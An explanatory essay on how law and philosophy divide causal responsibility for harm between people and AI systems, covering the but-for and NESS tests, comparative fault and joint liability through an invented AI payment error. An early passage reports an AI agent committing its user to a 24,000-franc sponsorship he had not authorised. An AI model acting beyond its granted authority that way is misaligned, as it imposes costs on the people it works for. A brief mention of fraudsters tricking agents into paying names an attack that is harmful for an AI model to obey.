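# Dividing causal responsibility for harm between humans and AI systems

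## What is being divided when a person and an AI system cause a harm together?

An actor is causally responsible for an outcome that it helped to bring about. Lawyers and philosophers have long dealt with harms caused by several parties, as when two drivers collide and injure a passenger or several factories pollute one river. AI systems add a new kind of contributor. An AI agent, a system that plans several steps and carries them out with software tools, may take the step that does the damage, although one person started the agent and another could have stopped it. Somebody then has to work out who caused the harm, how much each party contributed, and who must compensate for the loss.

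*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts one such case, which newspapers reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access, but not to spend that money. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao complains that public debate treats such cases as a choice between blaming the human who gave the instruction and blaming the company that built the system, even though tort law (the law of civil wrongs) has long had ways of spreading liability over several parties.

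### The contributors and a running example

Five contributors come up repeatedly: the developer who builds the AI system, the deployer who puts it into service, the user who gives it instructions, the victim, who may have contributed to the harm through carelessness, and the AI system itself. One party can fill two of these roles, as Heyneman did when his own agent ran up a bill in his name. Real cases often involve more people, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also lists safety engineers, regulators and certification bodies. The AI system can be a cause of harm, but no legal system treats it as a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it.

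A simpler, invented case makes the methods easier to compare. A firm pays bills for its clients. It uses an AI agent, which a software company built, to read invoices and draft the transfers. A payments clerk must approve each draft before any money moves. The agent drafts a transfer of $84,000 of a client's money to the wrong account. The clerk approves it without comparing the account number with the invoice, the money goes out, and nobody can get it back.

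Both acts were necessary for the $84,000 loss. It would not have happened if the agent had drafted the transfer correctly, or if the clerk had rejected the wrong draft instead of hastily approving it. The client is the victim, the clerk is the user, the firm is the deployer and the software company is the developer.

The arrangement is realistic. Bank of America indicated in October 2026 that a human should approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Such a rule puts a person in the clerk's position every time an agent makes a payment.

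### Four questions behind one word

Ask who was "responsible" for the lost $84,000, and the answer could concern any of four things:

- whether someone's act was in fact a cause of the loss
- whether that person's legal responsibility reaches this particular loss
- whether that person deserves moral blame
- who ends up paying

Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter and colleagues similarly separate causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility, and add "role-responsibility", the tasks and duties that come with a position. In their account, causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but never sufficient for either. The clerk's approval can be a cause of the loss whether or not the clerk owes anyone money or an apology.

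In ordinary talk, people blur the line between cause and blame. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers hear blame in it. Moral judgments can also affect causal ones. In the experiments behind *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave more causal weight, as well as more blame, to whichever party had meant harm.

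### Factual cause and the but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually settle the factual question with the but-for test, which treats an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the standard wording: conduct is a factual cause "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". The Institute adds that an act need only be one of the causes. Other causes, whether innocent or wrongful, known or unknown, do not excuse anyone.

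An act passes the test if the harm would not have occurred without it, with everything else unchanged. In the transfer case both acts clearly pass, since removing either one would have saved the money.

The test is appealing because it isolates whether the act made a difference, but "remove the act" is ambiguous because something has to take the act's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates this with a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tugboat, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Whether he would have lived had the defendant not destroyed it depends on whether someone would have thought to throw it, and thrown it far enough and in time. It also depends on whether, in the imagined world, heavy seas would have destroyed it anyway. The substitute we choose for the act is the baseline. For the AI agent, one baseline is a correct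 draft, and another is a human bookkeeper who also sends money to the wrong account now and then. The clerk's baseline seems easier to choose, because the natural substitute for a careless approval is a careful check, though even a careful clerk might miss a well-disguised error.

A deeper failure appears when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it, so no single one was necessary. The usual illustration is a pair of fires. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) takes its version from the Restatement. Two campers, Rosaria and Vincenzo, each go to bed without putting out their campfire. The forest is dry, the wind is strong, and both fires escape, merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it.

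Under the but-for test, neither fire counts as a cause. Without Rosaria's fire, Vincenzo's would still have burned the lodge, and without Vincenzo's, Rosaria's would have. Yet the lodge would still be standing if both campers had been careful.

The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose the firm had let either of two clerks release a payment, and both approved the wrong transfer at the same moment. Each could truthfully say that the money would have gone out without their approval.

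Judges faced this problem long before theorists named it. In a Wisconsin case, sparks from a railway locomotive started one fire and an unknown source started another. The fires joined and burned the plaintiff's property, which either would have done alone. The railway had to pay for the whole loss. Owen (1927), in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co*, reasoned that if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape and the innocent owner would bear the loss. Owen also thought it "impossible to apportion the damage" between the fires, yet some methods do exactly this by dividing fault into percentages or a harm into contributions.

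The Restatement now has a separate rule for such cases, under which each of several simultaneous and individually sufficient acts counts as a factual cause. It is unsettled how the rule applies when the other sufficient cause was nobody's wrong, which is the question that matters for AI. Owen was willing to excuse a wrongdoer whose fire merged with one that lightning had started. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, reported that the Institute was debating whether to bar recovery whenever the other cause was innocent. In Kohn's example, negligently unprotected staff expose a nursing-home resident to the virus, and so does a fellow resident whose brain injury prevents her from understanding the risk. Such a bar could let the home escape liability because the fellow resident was an innocent cause. An AI system resembles that fellow resident in one respect,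 since it cannot be negligent in law. If an innocent second cause were a full defence, a careless company could escape liability because its own software was also a sufficient cause, unless the victim proved that someone had also been careless in building or running it.

### How far responsibility reaches

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. By its standard, the oxygen in the air over England helped to defeat the Spanish Armada (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lawyers therefore add a second requirement, traditionally called "proximate cause", which is notoriously vague and is described in various phrases about remoteness, directness and foreseeability. The Third Restatement, which the Institute adopted in 2010, replaced the term with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023). It limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious"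 (quoted in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*).

Approving payments hastily is careless because money may go to the wrong place, so the lost $84,000 clearly falls within the scope of the clerk's responsibility. Now suppose the client's accountant drives across town to sort out the mistake and is injured when a tree falls on the car. The approval is a but-for cause of that injury too, since the accountant would otherwise have stayed at a desk, but the risk of being hit by a tree is not part of what makes hasty approvals dangerous.

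Under a related doctrine, a later human act can cut off an earlier actor's liability, but normally only if the later actor did something highly culpable, usually on purpose. Negligence is not enough, so the clerk's inattention would not by itself release the firm or the software company.

### Blame and payment

Moral blame depends on facts about the person as well as on causation. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase because a child has run into the visitor from behind. The visitor is part of the cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it, because they had no control over the fall. The same is true of a visitor who opens a door and breaks a vase that someone has just put behind it, because that visitor could not have known it was there.

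Control and knowledge are the two usual conditions for blame, and both could be in doubt for the clerk. If the firm allows four seconds per approval, or if the screen shows only the payee's name and hides the account number, the clerk is still a but-for cause, but the case for blame shifts towards whoever designed the job. Porter and colleagues warn that in practice blame tends to fall only on the nearest human. When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. The driver had been negligent, as the clerk quite possibly was, and it would be just as easy to blame only the clerk.

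The person who has to pay for a harm may be neither the one who caused it nor the one at fault. An employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself, a rule that lawyers call vicarious liability. A contract can also shift the loss before anything has gone wrong. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reported that in November 2026 large American banks were telling customers that they would bear the loss if an agent got hacked or made a mistake. Such a notice gives the bank's position on who bears the loss, but it does not establish who caused it.

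The rules for payments by AI agents are still unsettled. Albu reports that Bank of America is keeping its restrictions on agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI has authorised. In Britain, RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* raises the similar question of who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying, and its author, Arzu Abbasova, thinks regulation has yet to catch up.

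### Three methods for one loss

Three established methods apply to the $84,000 loss, and each determines something different. The NESS test determines whether the agent's draft and the clerk's approval were each a cause of the loss. It counts an act as a cause if the act was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. A court that divides fault by percentages decides how much each party was at fault. The Shapley value measures how much each act added to the loss, averaged over every order in which the acts could be added.

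People developed these methods for different purposes. Richard Wright, a legal scholar, elaborated the NESS test to identify causes in cases where the but-for test fails. Courts and legislatures developed percentages of fault to compensate victims and divide the payment among those who owe it. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Ferey and Dehez, who apply that theory to harms with several wrongdoers, describe it as the study of rules for sharing a benefit or cost that arises from a common activity. A causal test determines only whether each act was a cause, while a rule for sharing a joint cost starts with a total to divide. Two of the methods can therefore give different answers about the same transfer without either being wrong.

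## Who counts as a cause under the NESS test?

The but-for test counts neither camper as a cause. The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", gives a different answer because it starts from the conditions that actually held. An act is a cause if some group of those conditions, including the act, was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the act.

### From Mill to Wright

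The test rests on John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century point that almost nothing happens because of a single condition. A dropped match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, dry fuel and nobody to stamp it out, so only the whole set of conditions is sufficient. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) trace the idea from Mill to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who in 1959 called a condition causally relevant if it was required to complete a set of conditions jointly sufficient for the result. Hart and Honoré were mainly interested in how ordinary speech picks out one factor as "the" cause, so they made little of this definition, and few lawyers noticed it.

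Philosophers mostly know the idea from J.L. Mackie, who in 1965 coined the acronym INUS, for an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, use Mackie's example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit is insufficient because it needs something flammable nearby, but it is a necessary part of the combination because the other conditions would have been harmless without it. The combination is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, since houses burn down in other ways.

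Mackie used INUS conditions to describe general causal regularities and kept the but-for test for particular events. On his view, two merged fires together cause a house's destruction, but neither fire is a cause on its own. Richard Wright named the NESS test in 1985 and defended it at length in 1988 and 2011. He applied a weaker kind of necessity to particular events, requiring only that a cause be a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, so each fire counts as a cause. Ingeborg Puppe, a German legal scholar, had published much the same test in 1980, and for many years neither knew of the other's work.

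Wright, G'sell and Ferey (2016), in *Introduction*, distinguish three grades of necessity, from strongest to weakest. A condition is strictly necessary if the harm could never occur without it, strongly necessary if this particular harm would not have occurred without it (the but-for test), and weakly necessary if it was needed to make some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm (the NESS test). The but-for and NESS tests agree when only one sufficient set was present, as in the case of the lost $84,000. That set consisted of the wrong draft, the clerk's approval, the money in the account and the bank's execution of the order, so the draft and the approval were causes under both tests.

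### Two fires and Paul's car

The test takes three steps:

1. List the conditions that actually held.
2. Choose a subset of them that was enough for the harm.
3. Take the act out of the subset. If the rest is no longer enough, the act was a cause. If the rest is still enough, try another subset.

An act fails the test only when there is no sufficient set of conditions in which it is necessary. Step 3 excludes irrelevant facts. Without it, the colour of Rosaria's hat would count as a cause of the lodge burning down, since anyone can add that fact to a set that is already sufficient.

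For Rosaria's campfire, the subset is her fire, the dry forest, the strong wind, a lodge in the fire's path, and the absence of rain or firefighters. Together these were enough to destroy the lodge, but without her fire the others would not have been, so her fire was a cause. The same reasoning makes Vincenzo's fire a cause when it replaces hers in the subset.

Rosaria's list can leave out Vincenzo's fire because, as Wright and Puppe argue, the list is only a selection from the real facts and does not describe an imaginary world in which his fire never burned. His fire still matters for one check, whether it stopped Rosaria's fire from taking effect. It did not, because the fires merged.

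The Restatement's commentary has a harder case, usually known as Paul's car. Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on Paul's car, which is parked at a mountain overlook, and it rolls over the edge. One person's weight would not have moved it far enough, but any two would have. Nobody's push was necessary, because the other two would have sent the car over. Nobody's push was sufficient either, so the reasoning that made the railway liable for its locomotive's fire does not apply. Leaving out background conditions such as the slope, the minimal sufficient sets are:

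- Able's push and Baker's push
- Able's push and Charlie's push
- Baker's push and Charlie's push

All three pushes together were also sufficient, but that set is not minimal, because it would still be sufficient with one push removed. Without Able's push, the first set contains only Baker's, which would not move the car alone, so Able's push was a cause. The same reasoning applies to Baker and Charlie.

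Wright and Puppe find this pattern when three votes are cast for a measure that needs two, and they cite a 1990 German decision about votes and a 1904 New York pollution case. It could easily occur in the payments firm if a large transfer needed two approvals out of three, from a clerk, a manager and an AI checking program, and all three approved a wrong one. Each approval, including the program's, would be a cause.

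A defender of the but-for test might try to reach these results by describing the harm more exactly, but this makes nearly everything a cause. Rosaria's fire would count because the lodge would not have burned with exactly that pattern of debris without it. Similarly, Fumerton and Kress point out that a pedestrian walking past a shooting exerts a slight gravitational pull on the bullet, so the victim would not have died in exactly that way without the pedestrian.

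### How much of it American law has adopted

The test in the first two Restatements, of 1934 and 1965, was whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, objects that this phrase combines two separate questions, whether an act contributed at all and how far the actor's responsibility should extend. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement has the but-for test in section 26 and a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes in section 27.

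The commentary to section 27 relies on the NESS test, but the section's wording does not match it. Under section 27, an act counts as a cause if it alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm, at the same time, had the other acts not occurred. That wording fits the campfires but does not obviously fit Paul's car, since Able's push would have caused nothing without the other two. Only the commentary brings that case in. Wright and Puppe add that the section gives no way to tell two merged fires from a fire that arrives too late.

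Under section 36, an actor who makes only a trivial contribution to an overdetermined harm is not liable for it, although the contribution is still a cause. Suppose a chemical kills the fish in a river once the river holds 100 units of it, and three factories discharge 99 units, 1 unit and 1 unit. Each small discharge forms a minimal sufficient set with the large one, so both are NESS causes, even though the fish would still have died if either one had been missing. Under section 36, the two small factories are not liable. If the river had received only the 99 units and a single unit, that single unit would have been a but-for cause under section 26, and section 36 would not apply.

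Judges have been slower than scholars to adopt the test. In 2014 the US Supreme Court required but-for causation in *Burrage v. United States*. In *Paroline v. United States*, decided the same year, it found that one offender's possession of images of a child's abuse was a cause of her losses, although many others possessed them too. Wright and Puppe read *Paroline* as an application of the NESS test, even though the Court called alternatives to but-for causation "a kind of legal fiction". Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they learn of it. Wright is not a neutral source, but Fumerton and Kress, who criticize the test, also wrote that most scholars saw it as an improvement on Hart and Honoré.

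### Poison, then a bullet

Preemption has given the NESS test the most trouble. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018), Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Almost everyone would say that David killed Pamela and Claire did not. The but-for test does not count David as a cause, because the poison would have killed her without the shot.

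The NESS test seems to do no better. Claire poisoned the tea and Pamela drank it. Those two facts together look sufficient for Pamela's death, and her drinking the tea would not be sufficient without the poisoning. Claire therefore counts as a cause, just as she would if David had stayed at home.

Wright answered in 1985 that the set lacks a condition, because poison kills only someone who is alive when it takes effect, and Pamela was not. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she ends up dead whether or not she is still alive when the poison takes effect. It is also hard to know where to stop adding conditions, since some people might be immune, or someone might have given Pamela an antidote. Halpern thinks the root of the problem is that "sufficient" has no definition.

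Fumerton and Kress take Wright to mean lawful sufficiency, on which a set of conditions is sufficient for a result if the set and the laws of nature together logically entail that result. They show that this definition fails because entailment can also run from effects to causes. For example, one can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the pole's height.

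They apply the point to a case Wright had discussed. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port on time. Further upriver, a second bridge has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright held that the second collapse was not a cause because the ship never reached it. But the second collapse, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route together entail that the ship will not arrive on time. If sufficiency means entailment, the second collapse is a NESS cause of the delay.

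The solution is to require causal sufficiency, though Fumerton and Kress object that this makes the definition of causation nearly circular. Wright adopted it anyway. In his 2011 version, which *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes at length, a set is sufficient only if it meets every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the harm. Causal laws run in one direction only, so a flagpole's shadow cannot count as a cause of the flagpole's height. Each step of the process must also actually occur. Death by poisoning takes a series of bodily changes, and David's shot interrupted that series in Pamela's case, while the process that the shot began ran to completion. Similarly, a second fire that arrives after the lodge has burned down is not a cause of its destruction, because there is no lodge left to burn.

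Suppose a fraudster had stolen the client's password and scheduled a transfer that would have emptied the same account an hour after the clerk's approval. The $84,000 was gone by then, so the fraudster's process never finished. The draft and the approval were therefore causes of the loss, and the fraudster's scheme was not. The Shapley value may not reflect this difference because it depends on what each coalition would have brought about, not on which process finished first.

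The charge of circularity seems to me fair as philosophy but much less damaging in court. Judges already know roughly how poison, fire and bank transfers work. They need a rule for applying that knowledge to one event, not a definition of causation for someone who has no concept of it. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that an account built on causal sufficiency could still be valuable.

### Writing "sufficient" down

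Computer scientists have tried to remove the vagueness with structural equations, which state how each variable's value depends on the values of others. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, defines a set of facts as strongly sufficient for a result if it stays sufficient no matter which other true facts are added. Poisoned tea is not strongly sufficient for the victim's death if a gunshot kills them first. The tea no longer guarantees the death once we add the true fact that the victim did not live long enough for the poison to take effect.

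Halpern's definition also has a flaw, which Beckers shows with an example. A supervisor will shoot the victim if a trainee assassin loses nerve. The trainee does, and the supervisor kills the victim. In this model one of them is bound to shoot, so even an empty set of facts is sufficient for the death. The supervisor's shot is therefore not needed for sufficiency and does not count as a cause, although the victim would have lived without it.

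Beckers instead reads each equation as a causal law and builds causation up from single steps. A fact C is a direct NESS cause of E if C, together with some other actual facts W, fixes E whatever values the remaining variables take, and W alone does not. C is a NESS cause of E if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C to E.

The standard trial case is a bottle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at it, both aim well, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Three equations describe the scene:

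- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Suzy's throw made her rock hit the bottle, and the hit shattered it, so the chain is complete and her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because a chain from it would have to include his rock hitting the bottle, which never happened.

Now suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Her not throwing was needed for Billy's rock to hit, and that hit shattered the bottle, so by the chain rule her not throwing is a cause. Beckers finds this unacceptable and also requires that some alternative to the act would not have led to the same result along the same route or part of it. If Suzy had thrown, the bottle would have broken through her own rock's behaviour, which is already part of the route from her not throwing, so her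 not throwing no longer counts as a cause. Her throw in the original story still counts, because the alternative runs through Billy's rock, which was not on her throw's route. Beckers calls this the Counterfactual NESS definition and offers it as a compromise. Wright may not accept it, since it brings back a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

Neither formal version settles a case on its own. If the model leaves out the two "hits" variables and specifies only that the bottle shatters if either child throws, both throws count as causes. The modeler has to include the fact that Suzy's rock arrived first, and in a dispute that is usually the fact at issue. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because people then argue about which model fits the world instead of about the meaning of "cause".

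### Chance, and too many causes

The NESS test requires a set of conditions that guarantees the result, so it can miss causes if the world contains real chance. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays. It explodes after five minutes. Planting the bomb was obviously a cause, but the NESS test doesn't count it as one because no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion. The but-for test does, though it too fails if a second, clockwork bomb would have exploded ten minutes later.

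Puppe would count a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the harm. Wright objects that anything that merely increased a risk would then count as a cause of whatever followed.

The problem affects AI systems indirectly. A language model usually picks its words with a random draw, so the same invoice can produce a correct draft on one run and a wrong one on the next. Once a draft had reached the clerk, that draft and the clerk's approval were enough to move the money. It is harder to show that the developer's choices in training were a cause of the draft. In principle the random draw can be added to the list of conditions, but an investigator may have no record of it.

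Like the but-for test, the NESS test counts a great many things as causes. When a switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the crash would not have happened if Bill Gates had been watching the switchman closely. Gates's absence is therefore as much a NESS condition as the switchman's failure. Fumerton and Kress are not much troubled by this, and rightly, because a court examines only wrongful conduct and Gates did nothing wrong.

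### When one contribution was already enough

The pushes on Paul's car are equal, but even the test's inventors disagree about unequal ones. Suppose that 100 units of a toxin are enough to cause an illness, and that one company exposes a worker to 100 units while another exposes the same worker to 5 at the same time. The 100-unit dose is a cause under any test. The 5-unit dose is not necessary for the illness, and any set of conditions that includes the whole 100-unit dose is sufficient without it.

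Wright solves this by describing the larger dose differently. A company that released 100 units also released at least 95. A set containing "at least 95 units" and the other company's 5 units is sufficient for the harm, but would not be without the 5, so the smaller dose counts as a cause. The argument is that it makes no physical difference which company supplied which units. If twenty-one companies had each released 5 units, each would be a cause, by the same reasoning as for Paul's car.

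Puppe refuses to split a real contribution in this way, and holds that a condition insufficient by itself is not a cause when another condition was sufficient by itself. The Restatement leaves the question open. Wright and Puppe set out the disagreement in their joint article.

For Halpern, whether the smaller contributor is a cause depends on what the larger one could have done. In his example, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 are enough for injury. If the first defendant could only have discharged 0 or 15 units, the second defendant's 13 units are not a cause. If the first could have discharged any amount, such as 4 units, the 13 units are a cause. This seems odd as a claim about what happened in the river, since the same discharges occurred in both cases.

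Wright later proposed a simpler rule for such cases, under which any condition that was part of the completed process counts as a cause, even if there was more of it than the process needed. One reason is that the amounts can be impossible to prove. In *Corey v. Havener*, a 1902 Massachusetts case, two motorcycles startled a horse, and nobody could have proved how much noise each made or how much was enough to startle it. The court asked only whether each rider had contributed.

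### A cause or not a cause

Every version of the test gives a yes-or-no answer. Halpern compares a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0 with one who wins by 6 to 5. Each supporting vote is a cause of the victory in both elections, although a single vote seems to matter much more in the close one. The 99-unit factory and the 1-unit factory are also both causes of the dead fish, and the test does not rank them. Some writers have tried to derive degrees of causation from the sufficient sets, but that requires a rule the test does not contain.

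In the payments case, the causal finding would be the same whether the draft was the agent's first mistake in a year or its tenth that morning, and whether the clerk looked at it for a minute or not at all. The firm and the software company could agree on every causal finding and still not know what each owes.

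## How do courts turn fault into percentages?

An American jury would decide what the firm and the software company each owe by assigning each a percentage of the fault. English and American courts treated fault as all or nothing for most of the nineteenth century and well into the twentieth. The pressure to change came from cases in which the victim had also been careless.

### Victims who were partly at fault

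In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809, Forrester had left a pole across part of a road while repairing his house. Butterfield rode into it at speed, at dusk, and was badly hurt. He won no damages, because a rider taking ordinary care would have seen the pole. Under this rule, called contributory negligence, even slight carelessness by the victim defeated the whole claim if it helped cause the harm, although the defendant might have been far more careless.

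Judges softened the rule with exceptions. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a donkey's owner left it on a highway with its forefeet tied, and a wagon ran it over. The owner still won because the wagon driver had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. This exception, known as "last clear chance", moved the loss from one side to the other without dividing it.

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the victim's award shrinks by the victim's own share. Mississippi adopted the rule by statute in 1910 and Wisconsin in 1931, but most states did not follow until the 1970s. The supreme courts of Florida (1973) and California (1975) adopted it by judicial decision. In shipping accidents, American courts had long split the damage equally whenever both sides were to blame. The US Supreme Court replaced that equal split with a proportional one in *United States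 v. Reliable Transfer* (1975), a case about a stranded tanker in which the crew bore 75% of the fault and the Coast Guard 25%. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for most claims, the District of Columbia still apply contributory negligence, which generally bars victims who were partly at fault from recovering anything.

Comparative fault has one pure form and two modified forms. Under the pure form, a victim who was 90% at fault still collects 10% of the loss. Under a 50% bar, a victim whose share reaches 50% collects nothing. Under a 51% bar, a victim who was exactly 50% at fault still collects, but one who was more than 50% at fault does not.

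Suppose the client in the payments case had received an automatic message asking it to confirm the new account number, and had ignored it. The client's recovery out of the $84,000 would depend on the state and on how serious the jury thought this was:

| Rule | Client 10% at fault | Client 50% at fault | Client 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | $75,600 | $42,000 | $33,600 |
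| 50% bar | $75,600 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% bar | $75,600 | $42,000 | $0 |

Under a 51% bar, raising the client's share of fault from 50% to 51% costs it $42,000, although no juror could explain the difference between those two degrees of carelessness. Jurors who know about the bar may be tempted to choose a percentage that avoids it, and researchers have studied this with mock juries. Florida used pure comparative negligence for fifty years, then switched to a 51% bar for most negligence claims in 2023.

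### Several defendants, one of them bankrupt

Percentages also determine each defendant's share of the loss, but a defendant may be unable to pay it. Suppose the jury assigns 10% of the fault to the client, 30% to the firm (which is liable for its clerk's fault) and 60% to the software company. The client's recoverable loss is $75,600, of which the firm's share is $25,200 and the software company's is $50,400.

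Under joint and several liability, the client may collect the full $75,600 from either defendant. If the firm pays it all, it can then sue the software company for that company's $50,400 share in a claim for contribution. The common law long refused such claims, so whichever wrongdoer the victim chose to sue bore the whole loss. When legislatures first allowed them, they often divided the damages equally among the defendants, which would make each pay $37,800 here. Most states that keep contribution now divide the damages by the jury's percentages.

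If the software company is bankrupt, the firm cannot recover any contribution from it and pays $75,600 despite having only 30% of the fault. Defenders of joint and several liability point out that the firm's carelessness was a cause of the whole loss and that somebody has to bear the share the company cannot pay. They would rather a wrongdoer bear it than the victim. That argument is weaker when the victim was also at fault, as the client was here.

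Several liability puts the risk of bankruptcy on the victim. The firm pays its $25,200 and the client never sees the rest.

Most American states have settled on something in between, and there is no majority view on what. When the American Law Institute published its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* in 2000, it declined to choose and set out five alternative schemes. Besides the two pure rules, they are:

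- Joint and several liability with reallocation, under which the remaining parties, including a victim at fault, absorb an uncollectible share in proportion to their own percentages. The client and the firm stand at 10 to 30, so they split the missing $50,400 into $12,600 and $37,800.
- A threshold, often 50%, below which a defendant pays only its own share.
- A split by type of loss. California, since a ballot measure in 1986, has kept joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

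With the software company bankrupt, the results are these:

| Rule | Firm pays | Client is left bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $75,600 | $8,400 |
| Several liability | $25,200 | $58,800 |
| Reallocation | $63,000 | $21,000 |
| Threshold of 50% | $25,200 | $58,800 |
| Split by type of loss | $75,600 | $8,400 |

The threshold rule gives a different result if the firm goes bankrupt instead. The software company is more than 50% at fault, so it would owe the full $75,600. The split by type of loss makes no difference to the client, because stolen or misdirected money is purely an economic loss.

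These rules matter a good deal for harms that involve AI because a driver or a clerk rarely has enough money to cover a serious loss, while a large developer usually does. Under several liability, the victim is likely to recover less with every percentage point of fault that moves from the developer to the individual user. The developer therefore has a strong reason to argue about the split even when it cannot escape liability. The positions reverse when the developer is a start-up and the deployer is a bank.

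### Dividing by causation first

Under section 26 of the Restatement, the factfinder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) first divides the damages by causation wherever the evidence gives a reasonable basis for doing so. It then compares fault and uses percentages of responsibility to distribute each part that cannot be divided further.

Division by causation is much older than comparative fault. Tortini's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* (2021), a law-blog post hostile to joint and several liability, collects the early cases, many of which concern dogs that killed sheep. In one illustration from the second Restatement, five dogs of similar size and ferocity kill ten sheep. Three of the dogs belong to one neighbour and two to another, so the first owes for six sheep and the second for four. A court can divide damages in the same way if 70% of the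 oil in a stream came from one factory and 30% from another. Courts accepted rough estimates. In an 1838 case a court let a jury assume that the dogs were equally capable of mischief, and in a 1920 case an appellate court accepted relative size and ferocity as a basis for division.

Tortini complains that twentieth-century judges lost this tolerance for estimates. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), two pipelines broke at about the same time and poured salt water into the plaintiff's lake. He could not show how much damage each had done, and the court held that both operators would be liable for all of it if the injury could not be divided with reasonable certainty. Later courts, citing *Landers*, made defendants prove their own shares or pay for everything. The blog sees this as unfair to companies that contributed a little. But such a plaintiff has been wronged by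 both defendants and usually knows less than they do about what came out of their pipes.

A second mistake at the payments firm shows how the steps fit together. If the clerk, working without the agent, had also typed a wrong account number and lost another $6,000 of the client's money, the firm alone would owe that $6,000 because the software had no part in the error. The $84,000 cannot be divided by causation, because the wrong draft and the hasty approval were each necessary for every dollar of it. If the jury holds the firm one-third responsible, the firm owes $28,000 of the $84,000, or $34,000 in total, and the software company owes $56,000.

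Skipping the first step would make the software company pay for part of a loss it did not cause. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to the two steps. Many harms in which a person supervises an AI system will resemble the $84,000, though, so the whole division will depend on the second step.

### What a jury weighs

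Section 8 of the same Restatement gives factfinders two factors for setting the percentages. One is the nature of each person's risk-creating conduct, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to do harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

The Institute's commentary explains both. The nature of the conduct covers how unreasonable it was, how far it fell short of the legal standard, and the person's abilities and circumstances. So it would matter whether the clerk had four seconds for each approval, and whether the software company knew how often its agent misread account numbers. Causal strength depends on how remote the conduct was from the harm, when it happened, and how well the harm matches the risk that made the conduct wrongful. The clerk approved the payment moments before the money left, while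 the company made its decisions about training and testing months earlier. But a wrong payment is the kind of harm one would expect from a badly tested payment agent.

"Strength" here is closer to how directly the act led to the loss. None of this measures how much of the $84,000 each party caused.

Critics object that the two factors are incommensurable, meaning that they share no unit in which to add them. Suppose jurors agree that the firm has 20% of the fault and 60% of the causal connection, and that the software company has the rest of each. Averaging the two gives the firm 40%. Multiplying them and rescaling the shares to total 100% gives it about 27%. On $84,000, the two methods differ by more than $10,000, and section 8 contains no instruction to use either.

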